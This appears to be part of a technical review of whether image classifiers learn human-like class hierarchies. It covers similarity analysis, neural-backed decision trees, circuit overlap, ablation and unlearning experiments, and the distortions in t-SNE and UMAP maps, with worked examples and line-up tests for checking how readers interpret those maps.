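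One philosophical reply, suggested by Churchland's theory of meaning, is that a state's meaning lies entirely in its relations to other states, so two systems with the same distances represent the same things. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the match can depend on which pictures the researcher chooses. In a simple example, one system compares pictures by straight-line distance and another by the angle between vectors. They agree closely on birds centred at (1, 8) and bicycles at (8, 1), which are far apart and lie in different directions. They disagree on dogs at (1, 1) and planes at (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction. Someone who identifies meaning with distances would have to accept that the systems share meanings for some pictures and not for others.

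A more practical reply is to find out which properties produce the distances. Mahner and colleagues extracted 70 dimensions from the odd-one-out choices of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and compared them with 68 from people's choices. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as being food. The network had many more that were visual, such as being round or green, or that mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same difference, and in VGG-16 it was stronger in the earlier layers. When the researchers changed the colour, shape and background of pictures, the dimensions responded largely as predicted. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) extends this approach to similarity tables in general, including incomplete ones.

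Classifiers and people often make the same choice, but classifiers' choices depend on visual properties more often than people's do. This is the strongest evidence from human judgements for the view that the relationships classifiers learn are mainly visual.

RSA can also make two systems look less alike than they are. Two observers who both compare rocks by lightness and grain size will get different distances if one gives more weight to lightness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a related problem in small networks trained to compute known features. Networks that had learned the same tasks did not reliably have the most similar distances, because some features influenced the distances much more than others. A network with a low score may therefore still have learned the relationships people recognise.

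### Whose judgements, and for what purpose

People's judgements depend on what they are asked. In the rock study they rated visual similarity, but in the THINGS odd-one-out task they decide for themselves what matters. People may also use different properties for different tasks. The map built from human similarity ratings explained 83.5 per cent of the variation in how people classified the rocks. Adding five more properties, and letting the model weight each one, raised this to 92.1 per cent. So people learning the categories were probably using properties that their similarity ratings mostly didn't reflect.

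Experts and novices may judge similarity differently. A geologist may separate two dark, fine-grained rocks because they formed in different ways, while a novice sees no reason to. A network that groups them together would match the novice's judgement but not the geologist's. ImageNet creates a similar mismatch, because its labels separate dog breeds as finely as a breeder might, while most of the people who judge similarity for THINGS are presumably not breeders. This may be one reason Peterson and colleagues got a better match with people from a network trained on everyday categories.

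Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements may vary between individuals and cultures. Scoring a network against the majority answer hides this variation. If 60 per cent of people group a banana with a dog and 40 per cent group it with a truck, a network that groups it with the truck gets no credit, although many people would recognise its grouping. Researchers could give credit in proportion to how many people made each choice, and report results separately for experts and novices.

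## Whether the network uses the relationships

A network's class relationships could match human judgements perfectly without affecting its classifications, because it can compute a score for "tabby cat" without first computing whether the picture shows an animal.

Evidence on whether the network uses a relationship comes in three grades. A description shows that the relationship is present in the network's numbers. A prediction uses the relationship to forecast something else, such as the network's mistakes. An intervention changes part of the network and checks whether its answers change. Only an intervention can show that the network uses the relationship, because a prediction can also succeed when the relationship and the predicted outcome share a cause. For example, fur might give tabbies and dogs similar feature vectors and also make the network confuse them, without any "animal" group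 being involved. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares interventions to knockout experiments, in which geneticists disable a gene to learn what it does.

### From description to prediction

Trees, maps and sorted matrices are descriptions. So are the results of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a feature vector as a much longer list with nearly all its entries at zero. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* trained one for each of DINOv2's 40 layers, recorded which ImageNet classes activated each entry, and found the narrowest WordNet category that contained them all. It then calculated

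coverage = classes that activate the entry / all ImageNet classes in that category

At layer 24, one entry responded to seven kinds of bird, with a coverage of only 0.119. At layer 36, 90 entries responded to several classes and had a coverage of 1, including entries for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. But full coverage is easy to reach for a small category. The whale entry responded to grey whales and orcas, both large animals that people usually photograph in the sea. The researchers left interventions to future work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that, on CLIP, most such methods produce hierarchies of only two levels, much shallower than WordNet.

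Filus and colleagues went on to prediction. They compared their graph of classes with similar output weights with another that links classes the network often confuses. In each graph, a clustering program split the classes into groups, and the researchers kept only the strongest links needed to connect each group. They then calculated

agreement = links in both graphs / links in the first graph

The overlap is the share of similarities that lead to confusions if the weight graph comes first, or the share of confusions that the similarities explain if the confusion graph comes first. Two random graphs of the same 100 classes, each with about 90 links, would share about 2 per cent of their links.

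The finding that agreement rises with the depth of shared WordNet ancestors is tentative, because the eight networks' average depths before clustering ranged only from 7.08 to 7.64.

The weights also predict confusions partly because classes with nearly the same weight vector and constant get nearly the same score for every picture. One network in the study linked "robin" with "stage", perhaps because both often appear against the sky and some instruments look like branches. Another linked coral reefs with boletes, which also grow in clusters. Links like these can predict mistakes even if the network has no category that covers both classes.

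### Making the tree do the classifying

In 2020, Wan and colleagues replaced a network's output layer with its own class tree, which they called a neural-backed decision tree. The method has four steps:

1. Build a class tree from the output weights, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Give each branch a weight vector, which is the average of the vectors of all the classes below it.
3. At each fork, multiply the picture's feature vector by each branch's vector to get a score, and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.
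4. For each class, multiply the probabilities along the path from the top of the tree, and choose the class with the highest product.

Multiplying the probabilities along each whole path allows the tree to recover from an uncertain fork. Suppose the top fork gives "vehicle" 55 per cent and "animal" 45 per cent. Below "animal", "cat" gets 95 per cent, but "vehicle" is split evenly between "car" and "truck". The products are about 43 per cent for "cat" and 27.5 per cent for each vehicle, so the answer is "cat". A tree that followed the likelier branch at each fork would have chosen a vehicle.

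Wan and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 on three collections, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Its own tree, without tree training | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Its own tree, with tree training | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet's tree, with tree training | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |

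(The paper's appendix gives 63.77 per cent instead of 64.23.)

The second row says most about the original network. Wan and colleagues point out that a branch's score is just the average of the ordinary scores of the classes below it:

z · (average of the weight vectors) = average of (z · each weight vector)

The tree therefore uses only information that the ordinary output layer already has. It just regroups the scores after the network has calculated them, but this can change the answer. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 10 for "cat", −2 each for "dog", "frog" and "horse", 3 for "car" and 1 for "truck". The ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 99.9 per cent. But the animals' average score is 1 and the vehicles' is 2, so the tree's top fork gives vehicles 73 per cent and animals 27. The tree's final probabilities are about 64 per cent for "car" and 27 per cent for "cat".

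Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because its penalty depends only on the probability of the right class. If the network first recognised an animal and then worked out which one, we might expect a picture of a cat to raise the scores of all the animal classes. The loss of 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and nearly 19 on TinyImageNet suggests that the ordinary network often doesn't classify images in these two steps.

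The remaining accuracy is not good evidence for the tree either. A high score for the right class raises the average of whatever branch contains it, even in a random tree. Wan and colleagues compared several kinds of tree, but not random ones of the same shape, so we don't know how much of the 61.93 per cent depends on sensible groups.

### What tree training changes

To restore the accuracy, Wan and colleagues added a second penalty during training:

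tree penalty = −log(product of the probabilities on the true class's path)

This is the same as adding up a penalty for each fork on the path. The top fork is on every path, so every picture trains the network to get the broadest distinction right. The weight of this penalty starts at zero and rises during training, because a strong penalty from the start slowed learning.

The improved results therefore come from a network that was trained on the tree. They show that a network can classify well using a hierarchy, but not that an ordinary network uses one. The same limitation applies to the results from the AlexNet that Alsallakh and colleagues trained on superclasses.

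The tree was useful as a training signal, but the trained network doesn't need it to classify images. When Wan and colleagues switched the ordinary output layer back on after tree training, the network scored 76.96 per cent on CIFAR-100, almost as high as the tree, and 66.55 per cent on TinyImageNet, higher than the tree.

Wan and colleagues took the lead of the network's own tree over WordNet's as a sign that visual relationships are more useful, but the averaging in the second step may also explain it. If n weight vectors have a length of 1 and every pair has a cosine of c, the cosine between each vector and their average is

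√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

If ten class vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.8 with each of them. For ten perpendicular vectors, that figure is only 0.32, so the average represents each one poorly. A tree built from weights groups similar vectors by design, so the average for each branch represents its classes well, whether the similarity comes from appearance, meaning or an accident of training. Wan and colleagues retrained many of their networks from scratch, but networks trained on the same images tend to develop similar relationships, so the tree probably keeps much of this advantage.

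The gap of three percentage points on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that the relationships are visual. Trees built from the network's weights also outperformed a tree that the researchers built by repeatedly choosing the most informative split of the training data. That tree reached only 64.45 per cent on CIFAR-100.

### Testing a branch on unseen classes

A person will call a branch containing a bird, a cat, a deer, a dog, a frog and a horse "animal", but "not made of metal" fits the same six classes just as well and also excludes CIFAR-10's four vehicles. Both names were made to fit these classes, so looking at the branch again won't help to choose between them, but new classes can show that one of them is wrong.

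Wan and colleagues also ran their test of branch names on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of new classes from TinyImageNet. For comparison, they gave the same pictures to an ordinary ResNet-18 and checked whether the class it chose belonged to the right superclass.

| Distinction | New classes | Ordinary network | Tree-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
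| Placental mammal or other vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or hoofed mammal | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The "animal or vehicle" comparison is the fairest because every CIFAR-10 class is one or the other. In the other comparisons, the tree must choose between two groups, while the ordinary network can give an answer that belongs to neither. For example, it might label a new carnivore a frog. A score below 50 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is worse than chance at telling the two groups apart.

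The ordinary network's score of 66.08 per cent is the relevant one for what classifiers learn without being taught a tree. It suggests that the "animal" group extends to new animals to some degree, but the baseline for judging it depends on how many of the 71 classes are animals. If 50 were, always answering "animal" would score 70 per cent. The gain from tree training reflects two changes, since the researchers trained the network differently and classified with a fork instead of the ordinary output. Running the fork on the ordinary network would separate their effects.

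Pictures of teddy bears test more specifically whether "animal" is the right name for the branch. The tree sent 90 per cent of them to the animal branch, most often to "dog". Wan and colleagues attribute this to colour and texture, and count it as successful generalisation to stuffed toys. However, a teddy bear is not an animal, so "furry thing" describes the branch's response better. A test using only real animals and real vehicles would miss this, because sorting them by either name gives nearly the same result.

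### Connections that related classes share

*Seeing Through Circuits*, the April 2026 study that found overlapping circuits for two corgi breeds, examined OpenCLIP and a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. It treats a network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to a later one. For each class, the researchers took 128 pictures the network classified correctly and made a copy of each with the object removed and the gap filled to match the background.

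They then tested the edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carried for the original picture with what it carried for the version without the object. If the score for the right class hardly changed, they removed the edge from the circuit. The background is the same in both versions, so edges that carry only background information should be removed. Shared backgrounds are therefore unlikely to explain the overlap between the two corgi circuits, although fur and body shape still could.

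They checked each circuit's faithfulness by letting only its edges carry information from the original picture and measuring accuracy on the class. In the label-trained network, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges kept nearly all the accuracy. The best earlier method needed about ten times as many edges to do as well. To compare two circuits, the researchers used Jaccard similarity:

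overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one circuit

Two circuits of 100 edges that have 80 in common have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.

When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different pictures, the overlap between runs was only 0.6 to 0.8. Circuits of equal size with that overlap share 75 to 89 per cent of their edges. About a third of the edges (34.5 per cent) appeared in at least 90 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Some of it probably comes from the choice of pictures, since the circuits became more consistent as the number of pictures rose from 8 to 128.

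The overlap between two related classes should therefore be compared with the overlap between runs for one class, not with a perfect score of 1. When the researchers compared only the edges that appeared in every run, dog breeds still overlapped much more with one another than with other classes. But many shared edges have nothing to do with how closely the classes are related. The researchers searched for circuits that tell two classes apart, using ten very different classes such as "tench" and "church", and most of the edges in these circuits also appeared in the circuits of both classes.

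Faithfulness is harder to establish in some other kinds of circuit. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined circuits made of features instead of edges. When the researchers kept only a circuit's features, the network did no better than with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring a few of the most active other features recovered most of the score, but only when the real circuit was also present, so the circuit was necessary though not sufficient.

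*Seeing Through Circuits* also weakened weapon-related signals along OpenCLIP's circuits for "assault rifle", "revolver" and "rifle", then tested whether the network would match harmless pictures to captions with danger-related words inserted. It did so 11.68 per cent of the time before the change and about 5 per cent after it, whichever of the three circuits was used. Doing the same along random edges lowered the rate to about 9 per cent, so roughly two fifths of the effect didn't require the weapon circuits.

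All three circuits worked about equally well, which suggests that they share something the network uses when it matches pictures to captions. Repeating the procedure with the circuit for an unrelated class, such as "tench", would strengthen this conclusion, as would measuring which classes the network then recognises less accurately.

### Removing an "animal" direction

A more decisive test would remove the supposed relationship from an ordinary classifier and see which classes suffer. One way is to subtract the average feature vector of the artefacts from that of the animals and scale the result to a length of 1. Call this direction u. For each picture, the researcher then removes the part of the feature vector that lies along u:

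new z = z − (u · z)u

The score of class k changes by −(u · z)(wₖ · u). Suppose u · z is 3 for a picture of a tabby, and wₖ · u is 1 for every animal and −1 for every vehicle. Every animal's score falls by 3 and every vehicle's rises by 3:

| Class | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 10 | 7 |
| Dog | 7 | 4 |
| Truck | 2 | 5 |

The network still predicts "tabby", but the second-ranked class is now the truck instead of the dog. Overall accuracy might barely change even if the network starts confusing animals with vehicles, so the researcher also has to check which classes it confuses.

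In the last layer, the result of removing the direction follows directly from the weights. Removing it from a middle layer would be more informative, because the later layers may be able to recover the distinction from other information. The test also needs two controls, a random direction that accounts for as much of the variation in the feature vectors as the "animal" direction, and a direction calculated in the same way from random superclasses. If removing the "animal" direction caused many more mistakes between animals and artefacts than removing either control, the network would be using something that separates the two groups. Whether it should be called "animal" would depend on the results for cases such as hairless animals and teddy bears.

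### Switching off groups of units

Several studies have done something similar with individual units. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy but can greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring". An AlexNet unit that responded to wheels mattered most for classes in which wheels are prominent. The network uses what these classes have in common, but in both cases that is a visible feature.

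Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed larger groups of units and checked the effect on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, and added an output layer so it could name the classes. They used a separate set of pictures to find units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then set one of these groups to zero throughout the network and measured how often the right class was still among the network's top five answers.

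| Units removed | Classes that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face units | dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body units | animals, clothing |
| Scene units | places, large objects |
| Word units | insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

Removing the face units cut accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes most affected, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the large drop isn't just a result of picking the worst cases. When they removed the same number of random units from each layer, no classes were affected much more than the rest. The more strongly a class had activated a group of units, the more its accuracy tended to fall when those units were removed (the average correlation between activation and change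 in accuracy was −0.57).

This is strong evidence that the network relies on some units for whole groups of classes. It also shows that the units' names can be misleading. ImageNet has no "face" class, and the units that responded to faces mattered most for recognising dogs. Prince and colleagues suggest that the word units may matter for insects because both words and insects have thin lines, or because ImageNet contains little writing. A researcher who had only seen which test pictures activated the word units would probably not have guessed that the network relied on them to recognise insects.

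The network was trained without labels, so it is not an ordinary classifier, but Prince and colleagues also found units selective for the same four categories in a label-trained AlexNet. An untrained AlexNet also had some, but they were fewer and weaker, and they were no longer selective on a second set of pictures.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found that suppressing the most selective 10 per cent of face units reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing 15 per cent of the face units towards "face" made the model report a face in nearly every picture.

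### Making a network forget a class

Machine unlearning is another intervention. It alters a trained network, usually for privacy or safety reasons, so that it no longer recognises a chosen class. If related classes depend on the same parts of the network, unlearning one should also make the network worse at recognising the others.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) tested this with a network that rates how well each label fits a picture. They made it forget sketches of one of 26 classes, then measured its accuracy on the others. Forgetting scissors reduced accuracy on pliers by 46 per cent, and forgetting tigers reduced accuracy on lions by 75 per cent. But forgetting lions reduced accuracy on tigers by only 9 per cent. A class-similarity matrix has a single value for lions and tigers,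 so it can't predict this difference.

These figures overstate the natural effect, because the training included a term designed to spread forgetting to similar pictures. Without that term, the correlation between a class's similarity to tigers and its loss of accuracy was still 0.63, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. With the term, Ahmed and colleagues found that most of the correlation came from the nearest class. The evidence is therefore better for a link between tigers and lions than for a broad "animal" group.

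On CIFAR-10, also without the term, the other nine classes kept 98.5 per cent of their accuracy on average. When the network forgot cats, accuracy on the other classes rose from 71.0 to 72.5 per cent, possibly because the network could no longer mistake a dog for a cat. Forgetting a class can therefore improve accuracy on similar classes, which may hide damage to features they share.

Other researchers look at how a network labels pictures from a class it has been made to forget. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network that had forgotten willow trees labelled 25 per cent of willow pictures as palm trees, 17 per cent as forest and 14 per cent as oaks. These labels may only show which class the network already ranked second, so they are better evidence of what it predicts than of whether it uses the relationships between classes. The study also reports that accuracy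 fell on classes that probably look like willows, which is better evidence of shared features.

Removing a class doesn't always damage related ones. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) removed classes such as "basketball", "revolver" and "school bus" from CLIP by changing a single layer, and reports minimal impact on related classes. Two classes can therefore share many connections while the network keeps enough separate information about each that researchers can remove one and leave the other almost intact.

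## Whether readers can tell learned groupings from accidents of the picture

Researchers can switch off part of a network and count the mistakes that follow without having to interpret a picture. But most people learn about class relationships from a class map, a flat picture in which each dot is an image or a class and similar dots should lie close together. The program that draws the map can create or exaggerate clusters of dots. If cats, dogs and horses form one cluster and cars and trucks form another, readers will naturally conclude that the network separates animals from vehicles. It may well do so, but they can't tell from the map alone.

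### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Researchers draw most of these maps with t-SNE, a program from 2008, or UMAP, from 2018. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the t-SNE calculation in full. For each item i, the program first turns the distances to all the other items into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the feature vectors of items i and j, and the sum covers every item except i. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The program chooses σᵢ for each item to match a setting called perplexity, roughly a guess at how many close neighbours an item has. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of items to get a single value, pᵢⱼ, for each pair.

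The program does a similar calculation for the dots on the page, where mᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + mᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + mₖₗ²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the dots around to make the two sets of numbers agree, by reducing

penalty = Σ pᵢⱼ × log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This penalty differs greatly between the two kinds of mistake. If two close neighbours have p = 0.01 but the map puts them far apart, with q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, to the penalty. If two unrelated items have p = 0.001 but the map puts them close together, with q = 0.01, the pair subtracts 0.0023. The second mistake raises the total penalty only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1, so a high value for one pair leaves less for the others.

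The formula also explains why distances between islands mean so little. With σ = 1, the numerator of p is 0.135 for an item at distance 2, about 0.000000015 at distance 6, and smaller still at distance 12. The last two values are both practically zero, so the penalty is almost the same whether the trucks are really 6 or 12 away from the cats.

UMAP works much like t-SNE. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, compares both to a physical system in which neighbouring dots attract each other and all dots repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter. On the review's four test datasets, t-SNE preserved local neighbourhoods best, while two older methods that don't focus on neighbours preserved the overall layout best.

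### Why a flat map must invent neighbours

Some of these errors are unavoidable in any two-dimensional picture, because at most three dots in a plane can be equally far from one another. If two dots are one unit apart, a third dot one unit from both must lie where the circles of radius 1 around them cross. The circles cross at only two points, which are √3 units apart, so a fourth dot cannot be one unit from all the others. Each extra dimension allows only one more dot, so the ten dimensions that Malashin and colleagues used for their UMAP distances allow 11.

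Suppose a network is in complete neural collapse, with 1,000 classes all equally far apart, and a two-dimensional map shows each class as a dot. Circles centred on the dots, with a radius of half the smallest distance between dots, don't overlap. They all fit inside a larger circle centred on any one dot, with a radius of the largest distance plus half the smallest. Comparing areas shows that the largest distance must be at least (√1000 − 1)/2, or about 15, times the smallest. Some classes will therefore look closely related and others unrelated, although every pair is equally far apart in the network.

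A flat map can also misrepresent classes that aren't equally far apart. Suppose one class is a neighbour of six others that are not neighbours of each other. On a faithful map, the six dots must lie within some distance r of the central dot and more than r from one another. The angle at the centre between any two of them must be more than 60 degrees, and six such angles don't fit into a full circle. The map therefore has to leave out a real neighbour or show a false one.

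Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved a much more general version. For the vast majority of possible neighbour patterns, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and this typically holds even when the items form clear groups. A classifier's neighbour pattern may be simpler than a typical random one, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many neighbours on a particular map are false.

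### The same map for strong and weak groups

A map can show the right groups and still mislead readers about how distinct they are. Bergam and colleagues start from a simple property of the first t-SNE formula. Add the same constant C to every squared distance, and each exponential becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the map t-SNE draws from given starting positions, because the constant becomes a factor in both the numerator and the denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula and cancels. Suppose related classes have a squared distance of 1 and unrelated ones a squared distance of 4, which makes unrelated classes twice as far apart. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so unrelated classes are only about 1.5 per cent further apart, but the map is exactly the same.

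Bergam and colleagues proved that every map t-SNE can produce, including one with perfectly separated clusters, can come from items that are almost equally far apart. In one demonstration, they altered the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1 per cent, and different alterations gave strikingly different maps. They also built an "impostor" of a real cell dataset, with the same order of neighbours but far weaker groups, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

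The order of the neighbours is real in such a case, so the map isn't entirely an artefact. But the animal and vehicle clusters could look equally clear at an early checkpoint and at one close to neural collapse. A tree drawn to scale can show the difference between the two checkpoints, but a t-SNE map can't.

### What goes wrong in practice

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on simple data whose structure they knew. When one group was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map. They then made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. The map showed this spacing well with the perplexity setting at 50, but when each group had 200 points, no perplexity they tried did so. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise formed dramatic clumps, which a researcher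 adjusting the setting to bring out structure might well have accepted as real groups.

The sharpest dispute is in biology, where each dot is a cell and its list of numbers records how active its genes are. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. For a typical cell, fewer than half were the same. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map correlated at 0.4 or less with those in the full data.

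"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a network trained to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, to show how arbitrary the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are. By the paper's two measures, both based on distances, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE or UMAP.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected to the choice of measures. They instead looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map. With t-SNE and UMAP, more than 90 per cent of these were the same type of cell, compared with less than 62 per cent for the elephant. Fewer than 40 per cent were also among the cell's nearest neighbours in the full data, but the others were usually still the right type. The cell types came from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so the researchers repeated the test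 on simulated data with known types and got the same result.

Both sides agree that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues' results make it reasonable to trust a map that shows "hen" among other birds, but give less reason to trust how separate the groups look. Cell types were much more clearly separated on the maps than in the full data, and Lause and colleagues regard this as a reason not to preserve the original distances. The extra separation may suit a biologist looking for types of cell, but it is an error for someone asking how strongly a classifier separates animals from vehicles.

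Maps can also misplace items that belong between groups. De Bodt and colleagues point out that on maps of human genetic data, a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one group instead of between two. A classifier's teddy bears could similarly appear among the animals or among the toys, which would hide their resemblance to both.

Drawing the map several times is a sensible but partial check, because a cluster that appears every time may still be false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes clusters that change from run to run on some data, and maps of other data that are extremely stable but fit noise.

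Warnings like these have had limited effect. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of program. Some of the researchers they interviewed considered t-SNE and UMAP "immune to criticism".

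Jeon and colleagues also sorted the ways people read maps into seven tasks. t-SNE and UMAP suit three: finding an item's neighbours, spotting outliers and identifying clusters. They don't suit judging how dense clusters are, how far apart clusters or individual points are, or how well labelled classes separate. Yet people often use the maps for this last task to explain how a classifier distinguishes its classes.

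### Activation atlases

An activation atlas replaces the dots with pictures. Shan Carter and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, using an ImageNet classifier. They recorded the network's activity at one position in each of about a million images and laid the results out on a flat map. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the activity in each cell, and had a program generate an image that would produce that average. Across the resulting map, fur gradually turns into snouts and eyes.

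An atlas shows more of what a region responds to than a coloured dot does, which should make wrong names easier to catch. But it still depends on the underlying map. If two unrelated kinds of activity fall into the same cell, their average may describe neither, and the generated image will look just as convincing. Readers also have to decide what an image of furry texture represents.

The best results from atlases came from predictions that could fail. The atlas suggested that the network associated great white sharks with something like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues tested this by pasting a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and the network relabelled the picture as a great white shark.

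### Hiding the real map among decoys

In 2009, the statistician Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a way to test readers' interpretations of a plot. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to researchers who design data graphics. The method has two parts, called the Rorschach and the line-up.

In the Rorschach protocol, readers see only plots of data with no real pattern. This teaches them what chance looks like and shows the researcher how readily they find patterns in it. For a class map, the researcher could shuffle the class names, draw several maps and ask readers to describe the groups. If readers confidently point out "mammals" or "household objects" on shuffled maps, the same descriptions of the real map are weak evidence that the classifier learned those groups.

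In the line-up, the researcher hides the real plot among decoys, usually 19 of them, and asks someone who hasn't seen it before to pick the plot that differs most. If the real plot has nothing special about it, the reader will pick it one time in 20, or 5 per cent of the time. With five independent readers, the chance that two or more pick it is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.023

so two correct choices out of five would be fairly good evidence, and three would be much stronger, at about 0.1 per cent.

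The readers' choices aren't quite independent if they all see the same 20 plots. One plot may happen to have a conspicuous gap in the middle that leads everyone to choose it. If all readers always agreed, five correct choices would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of getting all five by chance would go back up to 5 per cent. Using fresh decoys for each reader reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the real plot may be the conspicuous one by luck. Some later versions of the method use a statistical model that allows for such agreement.

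Readers also differ in how willing they are to report a pattern. Long and Kay, in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people looked at sets of four plots. In half of the sets one plot came from different data, and in the other half all four came from the same source. One participant reported a difference in 75 per cent of the first kind and 31 per cent of the second. Long and Kay combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity,

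sensitivity = z(0.75) − z(0.31) = 1.16

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Someone who sees differences everywhere will have a high rate in both kinds of set, and a sensitivity near zero. Two other participants had similar sensitivity for most of the colour schemes, yet one was far readier than the other to say that a difference was there. Anyone testing class maps should therefore include some line-ups with no real map in them.

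### Choosing decoys for a class map

The decoys determine what a correct choice means:

| Decoy | How to make it | What a correct choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Keep the dots in place and reassign the class names at random | The names fit the positions better than chance |
| Untrained features | Put the same pictures through the network with random weights | Training changed the arrangement |
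| Equidistant classes | Generate classes that are all equally far apart, with the same spread within each | The real classes are not all equally far apart |

Readers should answer a specific question, such as "On which map are animals and vehicles best separated?", because otherwise they may pick the right map for an irrelevant reason. Training usually makes each class more compact, so a reader could recognise the trained network's map by its tight clumps, without noticing how the clumps are arranged. Showing one dot per class, at the average of its pictures, would remove that clue.

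Shuffling the labels is a surprisingly poor test for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Suppose a map arranges them in a ring. The four vehicles are side by side in ten of their 210 possible placements, so a straight line separates them from the six animals in one shuffled map in 21, on average. About 60 per cent of the time, at least one of 19 decoys will show this perfect split, and a reader could easily choose that decoy instead of the real map. A clean line between animals and vehicles in a published map of CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the researcher tried several settings. A perfect split of CIFAR-100's classes would be far harder to get by luck.

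Decoys made from equidistant classes are the best way to detect neighbours that appear only because of the projection. But t-SNE can turn differences of 1 per cent into clearly separate clusters, so the real map might stand out from the decoys even when the relationships between classes are very weak. The line-up can show that there is some structure, but the researcher still has to report the original distances to show how much.

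Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *DRtool*, provide a test that doesn't rely on eyesight and can supplement these line-ups. It tests for groups that a map has wrongly split into several, a fault they say the untrained eye often misses.

### Naming groups blind

The line-up tests whether a pattern exists, but not whether "animal" is the right word for it. A researcher who already knows the class tree will find it hard to judge the names fairly. In blind naming, people see the members of a group without its name or its place in the tree, and each writes down what the members have in common. Other people then try to match these names to the groups, which they should be able to do if the names are good.

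If two people choose from a fixed set of names, the researcher can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call half of the groups "natural" and half "artificial". They would agree half the time by chance, so 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. For comparison, two members of Jeon and colleagues' team reached 0.62 when they first sorted papers into categories.

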